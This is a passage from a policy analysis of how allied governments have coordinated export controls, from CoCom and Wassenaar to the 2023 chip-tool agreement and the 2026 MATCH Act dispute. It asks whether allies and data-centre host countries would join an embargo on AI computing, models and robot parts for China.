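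Denying China good screws, gears and force sensors might make its military robots less reliable or more expensive, which would matter in a war, but it would not slow the development of the AI that controls them. The army would also probably be the last Chinese customer to face shortages, since the government could reserve the best domestic parts and stockpiled foreign ones for it. Civilian robot makers would bear more of the shortage, which would give them a stronger reason to invest in Chinese suppliers.

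## How allies have coordinated export controls since 1949

An embargo on rented computing power, AI models or robot parts would work only if several governments refused the same customers. Western governments did this for more than forty years through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which restricted trade with the Soviet Union, its allies and China. After the Cold War they replaced it with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement, which cannot impose an embargo. Since 2022, governments that want stricter controls have increasingly agreed on them outside Wassenaar.

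### CoCom

The United States, Britain and France negotiated CoCom in secret in 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test, and it began work early in 1950. It rested on an informal agreement, not a treaty, and its delegates met in Paris. By the time it ended, it had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO.

CoCom's members kept three common lists, covering nuclear items, weapons, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Each government wrote the lists into its own law and licensed its own exporters. A French company that wanted to sell a listed computer to Moscow applied to the French government. If the government favoured the sale, it usually had to ask CoCom for an exception, which any member could block. Governments could approve some less sensitive sales themselves and report them to the others.

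Because decisions had to be unanimous, any member could block another's sale or keep a new item off the lists. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States refused for most of the next decade to approve exceptions for the Soviet Union. Allied companies therefore faced a near-embargo on the most sensitive goods, even when their own governments would have granted a licence.

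CoCom had only 14 staff in the 1980s and could not fine or sanction anyone, so enforcement depended on each member's customs officers and courts. The United States applied most of the pressure. Under the Battle Act of 1951, it threatened to cut off aid to allies that traded in strategic goods with communist countries. It also required European companies to get an American licence before re-exporting American goods. Allies complained that Washington used these powers to delay their deals while approving similar American ones.

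American officials generally wanted broader and deeper restrictions than European officials did, as Mastanduno (1990) writes in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*. The allies mostly accepted that they should not arm the Soviet Union, but many saw ordinary industrial trade as harmless or even useful. The policy now proposed for AI resembles the broader American aim, because it would slow a whole field of technology, not just its military uses.

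The allies resisted stricter American controls in two disputes. During the Korean War, the United States led its allies in creating a separate committee for China, with a stricter list than CoCom's for the Soviet Union, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. Britain abandoned the stricter list in 1957, other members followed, and the committee merged into CoCom. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia, partly by claiming authority over foreign products made with American technology. European governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the restrictions within five months.

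CoCom survived these quarrels. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* examines how Washington and its allies still cooperated effectively in controlling technology with military applications. They disagreed about how much to restrict, but they shared a military adversary and an alliance they did not want to endanger.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

CoCom's best-known failure involved machines for making submarine propellers. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker just over half owned by Toshiba, supplied eight machine tools to the Soviet Union. The most advanced could move along nine axes at once, which let them carve the complex curves of large propeller blades. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the numerical controllers, the computers that steer the cutting tool. A precisely shaped propeller is quieter because fewer bubbles form and collapse around its blades,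 and navies find submarines mainly by listening for them.

Employees of Toshiba Machine and the trading companies involved knew that CoCom's rules prohibited the sale of the nine-axis machines. They applied for permission to export a simpler vertical lathe, and supported the application with a signed contract for reassembling the lathe abroad. Japan's trade ministry did not notice the deception. Because the paperwork described a machine that Japan could export, CoCom's other members had no reason to examine the sale.

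Hitori Kumagai, an employee of one of the trading companies, informed on them. By the end of 1986 the American government knew of the sale, and in March 1987 it told Japan. Japanese police searched Toshiba Machine in April and arrested two executives in May. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and gave the executives suspended prison sentences. The chairman and president of the parent company had already resigned.

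The American reaction was much harsher. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba electronics with hammers on camera, and in 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barred the federal government from buying from their parent companies. Japan amended its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and helped create a centre to advise exporters on security controls. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025), Japan's present system rests on these changes.

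It is less certain how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. The Pentagon concluded that they had contributed to a rapid recent quieting of Soviet attack submarines. Congressman Duncan Hunter said that the distance at which American submarines could detect Soviet ones had halved, and that the United States would need 30 new submarines, costing $30 billion. But Soviet submarines had begun getting quieter in the 1970s, before the machines arrived, partly because the American naval spy John Walker had sold secrets to Moscow that showed how easily the Americans could track them.

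Toshiba Machine was not the only supplier. Norwegian police found that French, West German and Italian machines fitted with Kongsberg controllers had gone to Soviet factories since the 1970s. The French company Forest-Liné had sold the Soviet Union tens of millions of dollars' worth of advanced milling machines, and the authorities arrested four of its executives. The Soviet Union could therefore buy from whichever member country checked exports least carefully, although each government had promised to apply the same list.

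### Whether the controls slowed Soviet computing

Soviet engineers built capable computers in the 1960s, but late in that decade the government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of machines that could all run the same programs. Smugglers took apart an IBM 360/40, packed it into suitcases and got it to the Soviet Union through Poland. Soviet engineers modelled their first IBM-like computer on it and a second on a later IBM 370/145.

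The first Soviet-bloc copies of IBM's mainframes went into production in about 1972, about eight years after IBM announced the original range and two years after it announced the successor. A country that copies a finished product starts after its competitor has begun work on the next one. Soviet engineers also lacked IBM's support, and the documentation they obtained was often unreliable. By one estimate, factories in the Soviet bloc at one point made only about 180 mainframes a year.

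The Soviet Union continued to acquire Western machines secretly. A 1982 CIA report estimated that about 70 per cent of the militarily useful Western technology it obtained came through its intelligence services. In 1983 the authorities intercepted a VAX-11/782, a powerful American computer, on its way from the United States to Moscow through South Africa, West Germany and Sweden. Another attempt to smuggle a large VAX failed in 1988. Seizures include only the attempts that officials discovered, so they are weak evidence of how many machines got through.

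CoCom made computers scarcer and more expensive for the Soviet Union, but its effects are hard to separate from those of the Soviet economy's own failings. Central planners gave factories little reason to innovate, and the decision to copy IBM diverted engineers from their own designs. Many scholars consider such problems more important than the embargo. Nobody can observe how a Soviet computer industry with free access to IBM's products would have developed, so the eight-year lag does not measure the delay CoCom caused.

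Circumstances were also more favourable to an embargo during the Cold War than they are now. The Jamestown Foundation notes that trade between the blocs was limited because the Soviet Union had chosen not to trade openly with the West. Allied companies therefore had little business to lose. In the first three quarters of 2024, by contrast, China bought around half of the chipmaking equipment that Japanese companies sold.

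The costs of export controls were already controversial in 1987, when a panel led by Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, published the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*. The report estimated that controls had cost American companies $9.3 billion in sales in 1985 and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The lost sales equalled about 0.2 per cent of American output that year.

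The National Academies panel considered controls an appropriate response to Soviet efforts to acquire technology if the allies developed and applied them together, and it did not oppose CoCom. It objected mainly to American restrictions that went further than the allies' and to obstacles to trade within the West. The Los Angeles Times article *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported the panel's advice to bring American controls into line with those of NATO allies. The panel also proposed that cooperating countries adopt common external controls and trade much more freely with one another.

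The Pentagon rejected the study. Stephen Bryen, the deputy undersecretary responsible for trade security, warned that weaker controls would give American technology to the Soviets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987). The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Western countries were spending $20 billion to $50 billion a year to offset Soviet gains from Western technology. If correct, the estimate shows that leaks were expensive, but not how much the controls saved, because the Soviet Union made those gains while the controls were in force.

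### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, but its members kept most of its lists in their national laws. In July 1996, they and other countries, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The Arrangement's members now include India, Turkey, Ukraine and South Africa, but not China.

The members agree on common control lists by consensus, and each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. They exchange information on arms transfers and refused licences. For the more sensitive dual-use items, a member that approves a sale after another member has refused an essentially identical one must inform the others, but only after granting the licence.

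A CoCom member could veto another member's sale of a computer to Moscow. A member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can keep a type of computer off the control list, but it cannot stop another member from selling a listed computer to Beijing.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in its founding text that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Its control lists therefore describe goods but do not name countries. Even if all 42 members agreed to list humanoid robots, they would have agreed only to require a licence to export them. Under the rules, Germany could refuse every application for exports to China while Turkey approved every one.

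Reform of the Wassenaar Arrangement would need Russia's consent. Russia has blocked additions to the control lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Members can still agree on modest changes. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records new wording on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights. CSIS estimates that adding an item can take up to three years even when conditions are favourable.

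### Controls agreed without Russia

Governments have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves, an approach that officials call "Wassenaar minus one". In 2024 several, including Britain and Canada, introduced very similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that in 2025 a growing number of countries adopted controls on items that Wassenaar members had discussed and Russia had vetoed.

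The European Union had to find a new procedure because its common list, Annex I of the dual-use regulation, traditionally copied the lists of the international regimes. A Russian veto in Vienna therefore also kept an item off the EU list. Member states may put extra items on national lists for reasons of public security or human rights, and France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden did so. These lists differed, which gave exporters in some countries an advantage over those in others.

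The regulation partly remedies this, because one member state may require licences for items on another's national list. The Commission published a compilation of the lists for this purpose in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Belgium could control a machine that the Netherlands has listed, but it does not have to.

In May 2025 all EU member states told the European Commission that they had accepted commitments to control items beyond those agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) then added these items to the EU's common control list. They included quantum computers and chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000, which covers Nvidia's H100 and H200. For these items, the EU had replaced a consensus that included Russia with one among its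 own 27 governments.

The latest update to the EU export control list took effect on 20 November 2026, the day after the American rule on remote access. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that it adds data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. It also adds several kinds of equipment used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. The 1,600 and 5.92 thresholds match a test in the October 2023 American chip rule.

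The EU has adopted only part of the American rule. Nvidia's H20 has a total processing performance of about 2,400 but a performance density of about 3, so the European entry does not cover it, whereas the United States has required a licence for it. The EU's additions also do not cover AI model weights or rented computing power.

The European entries do not name China either. They require a licence for exports to every country outside the EU, but a general authorisation covers many shipments to the United States, Japan, Britain and a few other close partners without individual applications. A formally neutral list can therefore treat friendly and unfriendly countries differently. National officials still decide on each application to export to China, and the EU cannot make them refuse.

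European countries outside the EU can join by copying its list. Norway incorporates the list into its own export regulation, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). Like-minded countries can therefore adopt controls quickly once a large group has agreed on a text, but the EU took more than three years after the invasion of Ukraine to reach that agreement.

### The 2023 agreement on chipmaking tools

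A smaller group can act faster if its members control the supply. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, Chinese factories could still buy comparable machines from the Netherlands and Japan. An American official admitted to Reuters that the controls would become less effective if other countries did not join. The three governments reportedly reached an agreement in January 2023, though they published no treaty or common list.

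The Netherlands and Japan each acted under their own laws. The Dutch government used its power to list items for reasons of public security and required licences for certain lithography and other machines from September 2023. Japan used the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to control 23 types of equipment from July. Neither government named China, and the Dutch trade minister described her country's policy as "country-neutral". Japan simplified exports of the same equipment to 42 friendly countries and territories, but exports to China still needed individual licences.

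The agreement closed an important gap but left others. CSIS quotes Kevin Wolf, a former American official in charge of export controls, as saying that Japan and the Netherlands had not restricted what their citizens could do to help Chinese chip factories. A Chinese factory could therefore hire a Dutch or Japanese engineer, who needed no licence, in place of an American, who did. The two countries had also not blacklisted Chinese companies or controlled the parts that China needs to build its own tools. Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial for licence applications.

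Chinese companies also used the months between the announcements and the start of the controls to buy equipment. Their imports of chipmaking tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. Most of the tools came from the Netherlands and Japan. Part of the increase may reflect ordinary growth, but an embargo announced months in advance gives the target time to stockpile.

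The allies have since tightened their rules several times. The Netherlands added older lithography machines in 2024 and measuring equipment in 2025. Germany added equipment for inspecting and etching silicon wafers to its national list in July 2024, and its officials told CSIS they did this to align with American controls. Japan announced another 21 items in January 2025.

Washington encourages such alignment by offering exemptions. In December 2024 BIS extended its authority to foreign-made tools that contain even one chip made with American technology, which in practice covers almost any tool. It exempted countries with equivalent controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea lacked such controls, so its toolmakers became subject to American licensing even for machines they built at home. An ally can therefore keep control over its own exporters by adopting restrictions that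 Washington accepts. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would put more pressure on allies that do not.

This method suits a product that only a few companies in a few countries make. MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking tools. Controls on rented computing power would need the cooperation of many more countries, because any country with electricity and imported chips can host a data centre.

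### What allied governments can legally restrict

Most allies have the power to restrict goods outside the Wassenaar lists, but their powers over particular customers, services and destinations are much weaker. The table compares these powers as CSIS described them in March 2025, updated for two changes since then.

| Government | Goods outside the Wassenaar lists | Named foreign companies | Services | China specifically |
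|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, through the Entity List | Weapons, and help with advanced chipmaking in China | Yes |
| Netherlands and Germany | Yes, on national lists; EU-wide entries since 2025 | Only through EU sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Only through EU sanctions |
| Japan | Yes | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction | No China-wide rule |
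| South Korea | Potentially, since August 2024, if a group of other countries also controls them | A list based on UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes; it listed Huawei and SMIC in June 2025 | Not under its export law | Yes, for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment |

Robots and their parts would be the easiest for allies to cover, since gears and screws are goods that a government can add to a national list. Japanese and German law would present few obstacles. South Korean law is more restrictive, because a 2024 amendment lets the government go beyond the four established international regimes only in line with "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". South Korea would therefore probably wait for others to act.

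Allied governments could list model weights in the same way, but Europe's rules exempt anything already published, basic scientific research, and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

Services are the largest gap for a cloud embargo. The United States extended its controls to American engineers in Chinese chip factories by treating help with advanced chipmaking as possible support for weapons of mass destruction. Its allies have similar powers over weapons-related services but interpret them more narrowly. If they adopted the American interpretation, they might be able to restrict some help to Chinese AI developers without new legislation. A new law would be safer, because their courts might not accept that renting out computing power for a shopping chatbot supports a weapons programme.

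Some governments have other laws that reach further than their export controls. South Korean companies need approval before they export any of 76 national core technologies, and the government also reviews foreign investment in companies that hold them. Taiwan reviews people who work on its core technologies before they travel to China. Such laws cannot stop every transfer of know-how. CSIS describes a Taiwanese study of Bitmain, a Chinese company that employed engineers in Taiwan to design AI chips remotely, so they did not have to travel to China.

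An embargo on China is legally difficult for the Europeans. German officials told CSIS that their export controls apply in principle to all destinations and that a rule for one country would require sanctions. All member states must agree to EU sanctions. The Dutch or German government could in practice refuse every licence for China, but this would be hard to reconcile with a promise to judge each application on its merits.

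No ally claims authority over foreign-made products as the United States does, so companies can sometimes avoid a national control by moving production abroad. When Japan tightened licensing for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies began making them in Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. A Japanese gearmaker facing an embargo could similarly supply China from a factory in a country that had not joined.

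These legal limits only partly explain the allies' reluctance. CSIS notes that Japan and the Netherlands already had the powers they used in 2023, and that Japan's dated from 1949. Negotiators had to persuade them to use those powers, and the United States now has fewer people to do so. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that BIS has lost officials who negotiated earlier agreements, and that it has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments.

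## Whether allies and host countries would join now

Most allied governments have the legal power to restrict at least some exports to China, so whether they would join an embargo depends mainly on what they expect to gain and lose. In late 2026 the European allies are willing to restrict some goods by agreement but object strongly when Washington sets the terms. Countries that host data centres may be easier to recruit than countries that make machines, because the hosts need American chips.

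### The bargain as an inequality

A government has a reason to join an embargo if, for its own country,

S + P + A > L + R

S is the security the country gains by joining. P is any side payment from other members, such as easier access to their technology, and A is the penalty it avoids. L is the value of its companies' lost sales, and R is the harm it expects from retaliation.

S and L are easy to overestimate. S covers only the extra delay that the country's participation causes. A government that expects its allies to cut China off anyway can get most of the protection without giving up any sales. L covers only the sales that companies cannot replace by selling to other customers. Governments also value the same delay differently. Japan is close to China and relies on American forces for its defence, so it probably has more to gain from slower Chinese military AI than the Netherlands or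 Malaysia does.

A country's gain from joining an embargo can depend heavily on who stays outside, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose three countries make all of the world's supply of a machine, and each sells $10 billion worth a year to China. Each expects retaliation to cost it $3 billion and values a complete cut-off at $15 billion. If all three join, each gains $15 billion and loses $13 billion, so each comes out $2 billion ahead without any payments or threats.

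A fourth country then starts selling an equivalent machine and refuses to join. The security gain is assumed to shrink in proportion to the share of Chinese orders that country can fill. The last column adds side payments or avoided penalties worth $5 billion to each member.

| Share of orders the outsider fills | Security gain | Lost sales and retaliation | Net result for each member | Net result with help worth 5 |
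|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 13 | +2 | +7 |
| 20 per cent | 12 | 13 | −1 | +4 |
| 50 per cent | 7.5 | 13 | −5.5 | −0.5 |
| All | 0 | 13 | −13 | −8 |

Without help, joining stops being worthwhile once the outsider can fill more than about 13 per cent of the orders. Help worth $5 billion raises that limit to about 47 per cent. If the outsider can fill every order, the embargo would withhold nothing, and the organiser would have to pay the three members a total of more than $39 billion a year to join.

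One of the original three countries could also stay out. If it took over the other two countries' orders, it would earn an extra $20 billion, compared with a net gain of $2 billion from joining. Payments or penalties would have to be worth more than $18 billion to make joining worthwhile. In practice, the incentive to stay out is usually smaller, because suppliers cannot expand that fast and their machines are rarely perfect substitutes. But it explains why Washington has tended to back its requests to allies with threats.

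### The MATCH Act

The dispute over the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, is the best current evidence of how allies weigh these costs and benefits. The bill covers chipmaking machines and their components, but not cloud computing, robots or AI models. It would require allies to give up Chinese business on an American timetable, so their reaction suggests how they might respond to a similar demand covering cloud computing, robots or AI models.

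Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026, in the U.S. House as the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) and in the U.S. Senate as the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Both versions would give American officials 60 days to list the tools that China does not yet make in high volume and to the market leader's standard. This applies a foreign-availability test to China's own industry, so allies should not have to give up sales of tools that China can already make for itself. The House version lists some tools from the start, including all deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography machines, which print fine patterns on silicon through a film of water.

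American diplomats would ask every allied country that makes such tools to ban their sale to China. The bill exempts factories that foreign companies already run in China. Allies would also have to stop supplying or servicing a wider range of items at certain Chinese plants. In the House version, these include all plants belonging to Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong.

Allies would have 150 days to comply after the bill became law. Washington could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equivalent controls. Officials would also have to tell Congress what they were doing to prevent China from stockpiling tools in the meantime. If President Trump signed the bill in the second half of December 2026, the first deadline would fall in the second half of May 2027 and the extended one in August.

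If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself. It would claim authority over foreign tools that contain any controlled American component, however small, or a chip made with American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that all these tools, including ASML's lithography machines and the etching machines of Japan's Tokyo Electron, rely on some American technology. In theory, Washington could fine a company that defied the controls, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. Commerce could lift the controls for an ally that later adopted its own, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules.

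The original bill would also have nearly banned servicing tools already in Chinese factories. Commerce would have required a licence for any servicing at the listed plants and refused to grant one. The House defined servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales alone would take years to affect them. Without ASML's maintenance, their factories would start producing more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months.

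The Senate version would have officials certify, for each ally, that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm American security. The House version would apply the controls to any ally that had not complied. ChinaTalk sees this mainly as a difference in tone, but the Senate wording would give a reluctant administration more room to delay.

### The defence bill

Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by 5 December 2026, but its chances had improved sharply. Its sponsors want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders have agreed to this, and that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. Congress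 still has to release and pass the final package, and the president has to sign it.

The negotiators softened the bill's servicing provision. It would now require ASML and other toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of banning them from doing so. The officials handling the applications would decide, rather than Congress. They could approve routine repairs to please the Dutch, or refuse every application, which would in effect restore the original ban.

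The package also includes two bills on AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and has provisions against Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to be trackable after export. Congress is considering cloud computing and chipmaking tools in the same package, but it would press allied governments to adopt matching controls only on the tools.

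### European opposition

The Netherlands has the most to lose because it is home to ASML. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that China accounted for 29.1 per cent of the company's sales in 2025 and that ASML expects about 20 per cent in 2026. ASML's total sales were €32.7 billion in 2025, and the German investor article *ASML Aktie* (2026) puts the company's forecast for 2026 at €44 billion to €45 billion. Sales to China would therefore fall only from about €9.5 billion to about €8.9 billion.

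The loss from an embargo would probably be smaller than those figures, because ASML expects demand to exceed its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028 and could sell some of its capacity to customers elsewhere. Analysts at JPMorgan estimate that the bill could reduce ASML's 2028 sales by about 10 per cent, roughly half of China's present share of its sales. Some of the difference may reflect Chinese sales that the bill would still allow, not sales that ASML would replace.

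ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, gave a higher estimate, saying that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the service revenue usually cited is only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen's estimate presumably includes lost sales of machines that Chinese customers would stop buying if nobody could maintain them.

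The Dutch government also objects on principle. It lobbied against the bill in June and formally rejected it in November, arguing that it must decide its own export controls. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far", as Stan (2026) reports in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. He added that the Dutch would ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if Congress passed it. On 4 December he also rejected the compromise on servicing. This is a change for a government that has adopted and repeatedly tightened its own controls since 2023.

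Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. Germany has a direct interest because Zeiss and Trumpf are among ASML's main suppliers. Zeiss has warned that the bill would burden European technology companies disproportionately.

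France has gone furthest in hinting at retaliation. Its trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would "have a response" if the bill hurt European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. He also said France would not react impulsively. The EU's strongest available tool is its 2023 Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets it restrict trade, investment and public contracts with a country that tries to force the EU's policy choices.

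The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told reporters that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". In private he urged ministers to keep their tone restrained to avoid provoking Washington, according to *Ευρώπη: Ετοιμάζεται για την επόμενη εμπορική επίθεση* (2026), an account of another Politico report in the Greek business paper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. An unnamed European official told Politico that the White House had distanced itself from the bill, calling it Congress's idea. European governments had assumed for months that Trump's willingness to trade chip restrictions for other things would stop the bill, and one industry executive said they had reacted too late.

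The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "extremely unwise". Fakti.bg's *EU opposes US over chip exports* reports that he plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. His cabinet and the Dutch parliament have written to Congress. Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports that Jetten declined to say whether the Netherlands would use ASML's position as leverage, but ruled nothing out. American companies need ASML's machines to make their own advanced chips, so the threat is serious. But carrying it out would hurt ASML's best customers and risk cutting off the American components that ASML needs.

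Japan has protested less publicly, although the bill would also restrict Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. The Politico report describes concern in Tokyo and an impression from talks in Congress that the sponsors might retreat on some of the broader provisions. The change to the servicing ban suggests this impression was partly right.

### The sponsors' reply

The bill's sponsors mainly argue that companies in allied countries should face the same limits as American ones. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials face broader restrictions in China than their foreign competitors do, so they can lose sales to Japanese and Dutch companies. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, endorses the bill as a way to close this gap in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

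They also argue that voluntary alignment has been too slow. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are thought to be running in China. Engineers there print each layer of a chip in several passes to make finer patterns than a single pass allows. This costs more and yields fewer working chips, but Huawei's Ascend AI chips depend on it.

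These purchases help explain why the two sides disagree about whether Europe's controls work. Šefčovič says they are effective and that there is "no leakage". If he means that European companies follow the rules, the sponsors can agree and still want the bill, because they object to sales that European governments allow.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that China would eventually use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market. If he is right, the Dutch are overestimating what they would lose by joining an embargo, because they would lose the Chinese market anyway. ASML replies that restrictions would speed up Chinese competition. Both could be true, because China already has strong reasons to replace ASML, and a complete cut-off would give Chinese chipmakers more reason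 to accept an inferior domestic machine while its maker improves it.

European critics have a good objection to the demand for equal treatment, because Washington approved large sales of Nvidia chips to China while asking ASML to give up sales there. Nvidia has since told investors that it has stopped selling its licensed H200 chips to China. The AI Overwatch Act would turn Trump's stated opposition to Blackwell sales into law, but the H200 is a generation older, so a later administration could allow H200 sales again. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask for an embargo that covers both chips and chipmaking tools and ends on the same date for both.

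### Whether the same pressure would work elsewhere

The MATCH Act's threat is credible because chipmaking tools contain a lot of American technology. Rented computing power is similar because data centres depend on American chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 already uses that dependence.

A Japanese harmonic gear or a Swiss roller screw contains no chip and may contain nothing American. Washington could claim control over its export if American design software or machine tools were used to make it, but that claim would be much weaker than the one it has over an ASML machine. It could also threaten tariffs, but those would hurt American factories that need the same parts. An embargo on robot parts would therefore depend more on the consent of Japan, Switzerland, Germany and Sweden than an embargo on chipmaking machines would.

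The United States has less need to coerce other countries over models, because American companies own the strongest closed ones. China makes the best open-weight models itself, so an ally that restricted its own weaker models would lose customers without withholding anything China needs. European developers might still have specialised models or data worth protecting, but an agreement to cover them would do little to slow Chinese AI.

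### Pax Silica

Washington has also tried to attract allies with Pax Silica, a partnership the State Department launched in December 2025 to build AI supply chains among friendly countries. Its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India and the Netherlands, which joined in June 2026. The founding declaration covers the whole chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. Members promise to pursue joint projects, reduce their dependence on suppliers that could use it against them, and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern.

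The declaration is a political statement that does not bind its members on exports. It contains no common control list or licensing policy, and no penalty for a member that keeps selling to China. The Dutch government lobbied against the MATCH Act in the same month that it joined, which it could do because it had promised only to cooperate on protecting technology, not to accept Washington's view of which sales are dangerous.

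Membership also does not guarantee easier access to American chips, which is the benefit that most countries hosting data centres would want. Singapore belonged from the start, yet in November 2026 BIS put it among the five countries for which advanced chips need a licence whatever their use. Washington may have had good reasons, since smugglers have routed chips through Singapore.

Pax Silica could still be a useful place to negotiate. It brings together several suppliers of chips and chipmaking tools with countries that rent out computing power, and Russia has no veto there. Members could agree on a common threshold for remote access or a shared list of refused customers, and each could then write it into its own law. They would probably ask for something in return.

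### Countries that host data centres

The inequality looks different for a country such as Malaysia. S is small because Malaysia does not make the chips in its data centres and would gain little direct security from slowing Chinese AI. A is very large because a country that loses access to Nvidia chips may lose much of its data-centre industry. L may be smaller than it first appears, since an operator with scarce chips can often find another tenant.

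Datasection's contract with Tencent is worth about $1.2 billion for some 15,000 chips, or about $80,000 per chip. If a Japanese or American developer would pay nearly as much, Japan loses little by turning Tencent away. If demand for rented chips weakens, Datasection may be left with expensive machines and debts, and it will complain to the Japanese government.

Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand trade heavily with China and have avoided taking sides between it and the United States, so their governments would be reluctant to join anything Beijing could call an embargo. They have less reason to stop their companies from complying with American conditions. A data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, can refuse a Chinese tenant because its chip supplier insists, without the government announcing a policy. Malaysia has gone somewhat further by requiring permits for chip exports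 and planning disclosure rules for data centres.

The November rule gives these governments a reason to cooperate more openly, because better enforcement may get their companies licences. But it also favours American-owned data centres over local ones, which gives them grounds to object. A government that wants its own cloud companies to grow might tighten its export rules in exchange for equal treatment, but it gains little from doing so otherwise.

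Commercial suppliers are adding their own requirements. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can track the location of their processors for American audits. A host government could welcome this as a way to avoid stricter American rules, or object that a foreign company was monitoring its data centres on behalf of a foreign government. The software helps to find chips that have been moved, but a chip's location does not show who is renting it.

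Among the countries that host data centres, Japan is the most likely to adopt a law on remote access. It is an American ally with its own security worries about China, and it took part in the 2023 agreement on chipmaking tools. But Japan also makes those tools, and the government would have to ask its cloud companies to give up Chinese tenants while the MATCH Act threatened its toolmakers' sales to China. It could reasonably want to negotiate both issues together.

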